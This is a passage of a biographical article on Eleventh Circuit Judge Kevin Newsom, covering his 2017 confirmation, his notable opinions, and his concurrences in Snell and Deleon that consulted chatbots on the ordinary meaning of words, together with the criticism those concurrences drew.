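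Blumenthal asked whether Alabama should leave the defense of condemned inmates to nonprofit organizations, and whether the system would be fairer if everyone facing execution were guaranteed a lawyer. Newsom replied that *Barbour v. Haley* had raised only a narrow constitutional question. He treated Blumenthal's questions as political and declined to answer them.

### *Roe*, *Dred Scott* and precedent

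Newsom could not attribute the views in the Yale article to a client. People For the American Way worried that the article's sentence about all roads leading "first to *Roe*," and ultimately to *Dred Scott*, might be a call for lower-court judges to follow their own views on abortion and marriage. The Vetting Room noticed that Newsom had addressed his advice to "courts," not only to the Supreme Court. But it found no sign that he would resist binding decisions in bad faith, and thought the most he could do was read them narrowly.

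Hirono asked whether Newsom could apply *Roe* when his writing seemed to rank it with the worst decision in the Court's history. Newsom said he could and that the link he had drawn was "purely methodological." He meant that both decisions found substantive rights in the Due Process Clause, not that they were equally bad. He added that commentators of all persuasions had made the connection. As an example, he quoted Laurence Tribe, the liberal scholar for whom he had worked at Harvard, whose treatise referred to the "inauspicious pedigree" of substantive due process.

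This is a fair reading of the sentence, which is about where a doctrine came from. The quotation from Tribe supports only part of this reading, though, because it places *Dred Scott* and *Lochner* in the doctrine's lineage but does not mention *Roe*. Newsom's article had also called *Roe* the "most infamous" of the Court's privacy decisions. When Feinstein asked what he meant, he said that *Roe* was perhaps the best known of them and had caused much controversy. Few people use "infamous" so neutrally. Durbin asked directly how he wanted people to interpret the sentence about *Roe*, and Newsom referred him to his reply to Feinstein, in which he had promised to follow precedent but had not explained the sentence.

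That promise was his main answer on every contested doctrine. Because the Supreme Court had held that the Due Process Clause protects substantive rights, he said he would apply its decisions and would have no problem doing so. He could not imagine a case in which a lower court might properly depart from a governing Supreme Court decision. Feinstein asked whether *Roe* was a "super-precedent," a term for decisions that have survived repeated attempts to overturn them. Newsom replied that the label made no difference because lower-court judges must follow all of the Court's precedents, super or "plain old." He would also have to follow earlier Eleventh Circuit panels, unless the Supreme Court or the full Eleventh Circuit had overruled their decisions or destroyed the basis for them.

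The assurance is strong for cases that a precedent clearly decides. It is less informative about cases in which judges must work out how far a precedent reaches, which are the cases the Vetting Room had in mind. Coons raised such cases by asking how Newsom would decide whether a right was fundamental, and whether he would consult history, tradition or the decisions of other circuits. Newsom said he would use the factors that the higher courts had laid down, and gave the same answer to each follow-up question.

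Three senators asked whether judges should follow the Constitution's original meaning or its framers' intent. Each time, Newsom said that text and history play prominent roles and cited Justice Souter's opinion in *Atwater v. Lago Vista*. Citing Souter was shrewd because Democrats could not plausibly call him a conservative ideologue.

Newsom was more forthcoming when Feinstein asked whether a circuit judge could properly question a Supreme Court precedent in a concurrence or dissent. He said it might be appropriate in some circumstances, as long as the judge still followed the precedent. His example was a 2005 concurrence by Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit about qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. At the time, the Supreme Court required judges to decide first whether the official had violated the Constitution,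 and only then whether the right was clearly established, even if the second question alone would end the case. Sutton criticized the fixed order, and in 2009 the Court made it optional.

Newsom told Hirono that his personal views of a doctrine would not be relevant to his job. But his answer to Feinstein left him free to publish his doubts about a precedent while voting to apply it. The two answers are consistent if "job" means deciding cases.

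### The Federalist Society

Several Democrats asked about the Federalist Society, which had helped Trump choose his Supreme Court candidates. Newsom had led the society's Birmingham lawyers' chapter from 2012 to 2015, and since 2007 he had sat on the executive committee of its practice group on federalism and the separation of powers. The Vetting Room lists William Pryor, who had hired Newsom in Alabama, and Paul Clement, a former US solicitor general, among his fellow members.

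When Durbin asked why he had joined the Federalist Society, Newsom wrote, "I like ideas, and the free exchange of ideas." He described the society as a forum for debate that presents a range of viewpoints, and quoted praise for it from two Harvard Law School deans, Martha Minow and Elena Kagan, whom Obama had since appointed to the Supreme Court. He said he had never felt pressure to join. As far as he could remember, he had attended only two of its national conventions, probably in 2003 and 2007, because they usually conflicted with an annual meeting of appellate judges and lawyers that he helped run through the American Bar Association.

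Feinstein and Durbin also quoted the claim in the society's statement of purpose that a "form of orthodox liberal ideology" dominates law schools and the legal profession. Newsom answered that he had no part in writing the statement and did not know precisely what the society meant by it. The second claim is hard to believe fully, since he had led one of the society's chapters for three years. He more plausibly described the society as a place for debate, and he had joined long before Trump used it to find judges. But an organization can host real debates and also promote a conservative view of the law.

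### Questions he declined

Newsom answered a few questions directly. He wrote that racial discrimination "undoubtedly still exists," that the right to vote is fundamental under the Court's decisions, and that it would be inappropriate for a president to disregard a court ruling. He also promised to withdraw from any case on which he had advised the US Chamber of Commerce's amicus committee.

Newsom refused to discuss matters that were before the courts or might come before him. These included the constitutional rights of gay and transgender people, whether judges could review an order barring people from certain countries, and the meaning of the Foreign Emoluments Clause, which restricts the gifts and payments officials can take from foreign states. He also would not give his personal opinion of the Supreme Court's decisions on gun ownership, corporate political spending, school integration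 or the Voting Rights Act, or say when the Court should overturn its precedents.

Such refusals are routine for judicial nominees, and the code of conduct for federal judges gives them good grounds not to comment on pending cases. Newsom stretched those grounds when Durbin asked whether he agreed, "as a factual matter," with Trump's claim that three to five million people had voted illegally in 2016. Newsom called this a political question that he could not ethically answer, although Durbin had asked only about a fact.

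### The votes

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved Newsom on July 13, with only Franken and Coons voting against him, according to its *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2017). All nine Democrats, including the seven who supported Newsom, voted against Trump nominees Bush and Schiff the same day.

On the Senate floor, Majority Leader Mitch McConnell cited letters from Republicans and lifelong Democrats praising Newsom's professionalism (Congressional Record, 2017). Shelby called him an "exceptional choice," according to Alabama Today's *Senate confirms Alabama attorney Kevin Newsom to sit on the Eleventh Circuit*.

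On July 31, Feinstein explained her support in *Nomination of Kevin Newsom* (2017). She said that Newsom was not necessarily someone she would have chosen, and that his article on substantive due process, his briefs in *Rasul* and *Roper* and his other death-penalty work concerned her. She weighed these concerns against the bar association's unanimous rating, the support of both home-state senators, and the absence of official opposition from any outside group. Alliance for Justice now labels its profile of Newsom "AFJ Opposes," but the text below the label concerns a possible Supreme Court seat. Feinstein did not mention his written answers. She spent much of the speech on the blue slip, and her support for a nominee who had both slips fitted her argument that the custom worked.

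She also said he had filed the *Roper* brief in private practice, but he filed it as Alabama's solicitor general. This matters a little, because a lawyer in private practice can turn down a client more easily.

The Senate held two floor votes. The first, on July 31, was on cloture, a motion to end debate, which needed only a simple majority. The vote on confirmation followed the next day. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2017) for each day gives the official count.

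| Vote | Date | For | Against | Democrats in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judiciary Committee | July 13 | 18 | 2 | 7 |
| Cloture | July 31 | 68 | 26 | 19 |
| Confirmation | August 1 | 66 | 31 | 16 |

The party figures for the floor votes come from ProPublica's *Senate Vote 180* and The Washington Times (2017). Many Democrats supported Newsom, but their support varied between votes. Whitehouse had voted for him in committee, but both of Rhode Island's senators opposed cloture, so by then Whitehouse had turned against him or at least wanted more debate. At least three Democrats who voted to end debate on Monday did not vote to confirm Newsom on Tuesday.

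Newsom was the third circuit judge the Senate confirmed under Trump. He received his commission on August 2, according to the Federal Judicial Center, and the Eleventh Circuit lists August 7 as his first day on duty.

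## Work as a judge since August 2017

The Eleventh Circuit held Newsom's investiture, a formal swearing-in ceremony, in Birmingham on October 20, 2017, about two months after he began hearing cases. O'Scannlain, the first judge Newsom had clerked for, administered the oath. Boney reports that Newsom's arrival gave the court twelve active judges for the first time in seven years.

Newsom told the audience that he believed the law is "objective and coherent" and that a judge who works hard enough can discern it and apply it fairly. He described cases as puzzles and the search for the right answer as one of the great joys of the job. To show that he loved the law, he mentioned that his first few cases had included a tax case, a bankruptcy case and one about employee benefits. Many of his best-known opinions since then come from cases where he found the answer hard to determine or thought the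 precedents he had to follow were wrong.

### Two opinions for the court

In *Swain v. Junior* (2020), inmates at a Miami jail argued that officials were violating the Constitution by failing to protect them from Covid-19. A trial judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, requiring the jail to enforce social distancing and take other precautions. The inmates had to show "deliberate indifference," meaning roughly that officials knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. The judge inferred this mainly from the rise in infections and the lack of distancing.

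In June 2020, Newsom wrote for a divided panel that vacated the injunction. He reasoned that infections can rise despite a sincere effort to stop them, and that failing to keep inmates apart does not make officials indifferent when the building is too crowded to allow it. The second point is easier to challenge, because distancing was impossible only at the jail's existing population, and the county had some control over how many people it held.

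The ruling dealt only with the temporary order, but Newsom later returned to the legal standard for deliberate indifference. In *Wade v. McDade* (2024), he wrote for the full Eleventh Circuit, whose panels had described that standard in conflicting ways. The court held that a prisoner must show that the official was actually aware that his own conduct created a substantial risk of serious harm.

*NetChoice v. Attorney General of Florida* (2022) concerned a Florida law that restricted how large social media companies moderate content. Among other things, it prohibited them from banning political candidates and required them to apply their rules consistently and make various disclosures. Two trade associations sued, and the court had to decide whether the law probably violated the companies' freedom of speech.

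Newsom, writing for a unanimous panel, held that most of Florida's social media law probably violated the First Amendment. He reasoned that a platform exercises editorial judgment when it removes a post or decides how prominently to show it, much as a newspaper does when it chooses what to print. He let Florida enforce most of the disclosure rules, including a duty to publish moderation standards, but not a requirement to give users a detailed explanation each time a platform removed their posts.

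A few months later the Fifth Circuit upheld a similar Texas law. The Supreme Court took both cases and in July 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, vacated both rulings and sent the cases back. The associations had challenged the laws on their face, meaning in all their applications, and neither appeals court had worked out what the laws covered beyond the main feeds of the largest platforms. The laws might also apply to direct messages or online marketplaces, for example, where the free speech analysis could be different. In her majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan nonetheless agreed with Newsom's central argument that curating a feed is protected expression, and she rejected the Fifth Circuit's contrary view.

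### Writing separately

Newsom often writes concurrences, separate opinions in which a judge agrees with the result but adds reasons or reflections. They do not bind later courts. He sometimes attaches one to his own majority opinion. In *United States v. Jimenez-Shilon* (2022), he wrote the court's opinion upholding a ban on gun possession by people in the country illegally. He also wrote a concurrence in which he doubted that courts should apply the complicated tests of free speech law to gun cases.

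His concurrence in *Sierra v. City of Hallandale Beach* (2021) is an example of the practice. Eddie Sierra, who is deaf, sued a Florida city because the videos on its website had no captions. Under Supreme Court precedent, a plaintiff in federal court must have "standing," which requires, among other things, a concrete injury. The panel held that Sierra had standing, and Newsom agreed that precedent led to that result, though he had come to think the precedent itself was mistaken.

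Article III of the Constitution gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies." Newsom argued that a plaintiff has a "case" whenever the law gives him a right to sue, and that nothing in the text also requires a concrete injury. This reading would seem to let Congress authorize anyone to sue over anything, but Newsom argued that Article II prevents this by giving the executive power to the president. He reasoned that enforcing the law on behalf of the public is an executive task, so Congress cannot give it to private plaintiffs who have suffered no wrong of their own.

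The Supreme Court did not adopt his reading of Article III. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, decided the next month, it required plaintiffs to show concrete harm even where Congress had created a right to sue.

The *Sierra* concurrence fits what Newsom told Feinstein in 2017, that a circuit judge may sometimes question a precedent while following it. His 2024 opinions suggest that he also writes separately to show readers how he reached a view. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, he wrote that judges seldom "show their work" when they choose one dictionary definition over another. He said he was writing separately to "pull back the curtain" on his own thinking, and admitted that this was a little unusual, even for him.

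Critics of separate opinions object that they make it harder to see what a court has decided and let a judge pronounce on questions the case does not raise. Both objections could be made against *Snell*. The court's opinion takes up 24 pages and does not define the disputed word, while Newsom's concurrence, with its appendix, adds 32 pages about how one might define it. But he joined the court's opinion in full and labeled his proposal clearly, so a careful reader is unlikely to mistake it for law.

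### *Snell* and the meaning of "landscaping"

James Snell, an Alabama landscaper, sank a trampoline into a family's backyard. He dug a pit, built a retaining wall inside it and added a decorative wooden cap around the edge. A girl later fell off the trampoline and hit her face on the wood, and her father sued Snell. Snell's liability policy covered injuries arising from "landscaping," a word it did not define. His insurer refused to defend him, so he sued it.

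Both sides argued over the ordinary meaning of "landscaping," or what the word would convey to a normal reader. Textualist judges such as Newsom start with ordinary meaning when they read laws and contracts. In *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, Judge Elizabeth Branch (2024) ruled for the insurer because Snell had answered "No" when his insurance application asked whether he built or installed playground or recreational equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy. The Eleventh Circuit therefore did not need to decide what "landscaping" meant.

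Before the panel settled on that ground, Newsom had spent many hours on the meaning of "landscaping." In his concurrence, Newsom (2024) recalls that he began with dictionaries but could not find one controlling test. If landscaping had to involve plants or other natural features, it would exclude walkways and accent lights, which seemed wrong to him. If it had to be decorative, it would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which he had done himself and considered landscaping. Photographs of Snell's project made him feel that it was not landscaping, but he could not say why and did not want to decide by instinct.

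Partly as a joke, Newsom wondered aloud to a law clerk how ChatGPT would answer the question. The clerk asked it for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping." Its answer defined the word as altering the visible features of land for "aesthetic or practical purposes," with examples that included paths and fences as well as plants. This matched Newsom's own sense of the word. Worried that he might be accepting the answer only because he agreed with it, he then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts, and ChatGPT answered yes. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, gave a similar general definition but a less definite answer about the trampoline. Its answer was that the project would count under a broad definition but not under a narrow one focused on vegetation.

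Newsom concluded from this only that Snell's work "just might be landscaping," which went against the feeling the photographs had given him. He did not say which was right because the case no longer depended on it.

Newsom proposed that judges who care about ordinary meaning should consider whether and how large language models might inform their analysis. His main reason was the training data, since one of the models behind ChatGPT had learned from more than 400 billion words, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. He argued that if ordinary meaning depends on how people talk, a system that has learned to predict their words should be of some use. He added that the models can use context to tell a baseball bat from the animal, and that they cost little or nothing to use. He also preferred them to surveys, which he considered impractical for courts, and to corpus linguistics,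 in which researchers count and study the uses of a word in a large collection of texts.

The argument from training data is incomplete because a chatbot generates a definition of "landscaping" rather than reporting how often people use the word in each sense. Its developers have also trained it further to give answers that users find helpful. The definition may be sensible without being a measurement of ordinary speech.

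Newsom wrote that no judge should ask a chatbot what a word means, apply the answer mechanically and enter judgment. He would treat the output as one more piece of evidence, alongside dictionaries, context and the traditional rules of interpretation. He also came to think that his trampoline question had been the wrong one. In his view, a model is most useful for explaining how people use a word, as a dictionary does, and the judge should then apply that meaning to the facts.

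He also discussed several risks. Models can invent facts, which he considered one of the most serious objections, though he thought it mattered less for general questions about meaning. They may underrepresent people who write little online, and they can miss regional usage. When he asked ChatGPT about "toboggan," it described only the sled, although in parts of the South the word also means a knitted cap. Lawyers might also try different models or phrasings until they get the answer they want. As a remedy, he proposed that users try several prompts and models and disclose everything they asked and received, as he did in his appendix. He also wanted a way to limit a query to a particular period, because courts give a law's words the meaning they had when the legislature adopted it.

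### *Deleon* and thirty answers

Newsom returned to the subject in September 2024, in the case of Joseph Deleon, who had robbed a convenience store by pointing a gun at the cashier across the counter. The robbery took about a minute, and nothing in the record indicates that he touched the cashier. The federal sentencing guidelines, which courts use to calculate a recommended sentence, add two levels to a robbery if the robber "physically restrained" someone. The trial judge applied the increase.

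In *United States of America v. Joseph Deleon*, Judge Robin Rosenbaum (2024) wrote the court's opinion upholding the increase. She wrote that earlier Eleventh Circuit decisions required it because they covered any robber who left his victim "no alternative but compliance." In a separate concurrence, which Judge Nancy Abudu joined, she wrote that those decisions misread the guideline, which should not have applied to Deleon, and that the full court should reconsider them. Newsom, the third judge on the panel, agreed with her on both points.

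Rosenbaum had looked up "physically" and "restrained" separately and combined the definitions. Newsom thought this worked well enough here but would not always work, since nobody could learn what "white noise" means by looking up "white" and then "noise." He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase "physically restrained," so he tried ChatGPT and then Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Both defined it as the use of physical force, devices or barriers to limit someone's movement.

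He then put the same question to Claude again and got a slightly different answer. This worried him, because a printed dictionary does not change between readings. So he ran what he called a "humble little mini-experiment," asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, in a new chat every time. The thirty answers varied in length and examples, but in his reading they consistently treated physical restraint as requiring tangible force, through bodily contact or some object. That agreed with the dictionary method and with his view that pointing a gun is not enough.

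The answers varied partly because a language model produces text by repeatedly choosing among possible next words, each with its own probability. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely word. Chatbots usually run at a temperature that allows some variety, which helps people who use them to brainstorm or draft. One of Newsom's clerks used a paid tool to ask an OpenAI model the question with the temperature at zero, which makes the answers as predictable as possible, and got much the same definition.

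Newsom also came to see the variation as an advantage. He wrote that if one could ask every speaker of American English what "physically restrained" means, the answers would differ in their details but share a common core, which is the ordinary meaning.

Collecting thirty answers from three models is not quite like surveying thirty people. Ten answers from one model show how consistent its output is, but consistent output can still be wrong. Newsom conceded that the exercise was "not perfectly scientific." The risk was small in this case because Rosenbaum had already reached the same conclusion using dictionaries. For the same reason, *Deleon* is a weak test of what a chatbot can add.

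Neither concurrence binds any court, and neither affected the outcome of its case. Snell lost because of his application form, and the two-level increase in Deleon's sentence stood.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a chatbot's answer may depend on the wording of the question. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested language models on questions based on disputes like Snell's, using different formats, and argues that training on huge amounts of text is not enough to prepare a model for this kind of analysis. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on how language models handle questions about language, reports that the leading models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones and that their answers correlate to some extent with human judgments. But the leading models can still give an implausible answer when they have to choose yes or no.

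Newsom had anticipated part of this. In *Snell*, he acknowledged that prompts can change the results and advised users to try different wordings and report the range of answers. He had also stopped asking the yes-or-no question by then. But in *Deleon* he asked the same question thirty times in the same words. His experiment therefore tested how much the answers vary by chance, not how much they would change with a different prompt.

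*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, discusses both concurrences and concludes that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025), a student note about the same two opinions, also advises against widespread use for now, because the models have practical problems. It predicts that their use will spread anyway, so it recommends ways to use them better.

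Another criticism is that a chatbot can hide a real disagreement about a word's meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses *Snell* as an example. A judge would normally compare several plausible readings and justify choosing one, but a single confident answer can cut that work short. This happened with one of the two chatbots Newsom asked about the trampoline. ChatGPT said yes without mentioning a narrower definition, whereas Bard set out both definitions and called the matter one of opinion. If he had asked only ChatGPT, he would have missed the disagreement, which is a good reason to follow his own advice and ask more than one model.

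Supporters of corpus linguistics dispute his ranking of the methods. *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, responds to the advantages of language models listed in his concurrences, beginning with the size of their training data, and argues that corpus tools are better. A corpus lets a judge read the actual sentences in which people used a word, and another judge can repeat the search. Newsom worried that whoever compiles the corpus has too much discretion over what goes into it. This is a fair concern, but it applies to language models too, and he admitted that he was unsure exactly what data their developers use.

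Other judges were also interested in AI. In April 2024, shortly before *Snell*, Bloomberg Law reported that Sixth Circuit Judge John Bush, who had appeared beside Newsom at the 2017 confirmation hearing, had said AI could make historical research easier for originalists. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a judge of the District of Columbia's highest court consulted ChatGPT in a dissent about a dog left in a hot car. He was checking what people commonly know about the danger, not what a word means, so the case is only partly comparable to *Snell*.

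In August 2026, Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* examined whether courts can use language models to interpret insurance policies, with *Snell* as its main example. Newsom had ended *Deleon* by saying he was more convinced than before that the models could play a useful supporting role. He also warned that AI would not bring scientific certainty to interpretation, and said he remained "happy to be shouted down."

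### Teaching and current position

Newsom has taught law for most of his time as a judge. According to the CV hosted by Harvard Law School, he returned to Samford's Cumberland School of Law in 2018 to teach federal courts, added a course on jurisprudence the next year and taught there until 2024. He also taught federal courts at the University of Alabama. He has taught "Advanced Topics in Federal Courts" at Stanford since fall 2023 and at Yale since spring 2024.

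Newsom first taught his newer course, "Interpreting Written Law: Formalism, Pragmatism, and Beyond," at the University of Chicago in the fall of 2025, then at Harvard the following spring. Broadly, formalists decide cases by the text and established rules, while pragmatists give more weight to purposes and consequences. Newsom and Alana Frederick covered the same debate in "Snails, Trains, and Pragmatist Claims" (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025), a review of a book in which the retired justice Stephen Breyer defends pragmatism against textualism.

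As of December 2026, Newsom is an active judge on the Eleventh Circuit and works from the federal courthouse in Birmingham. Harvard Law School lists him as a lecturer for spring 2027.
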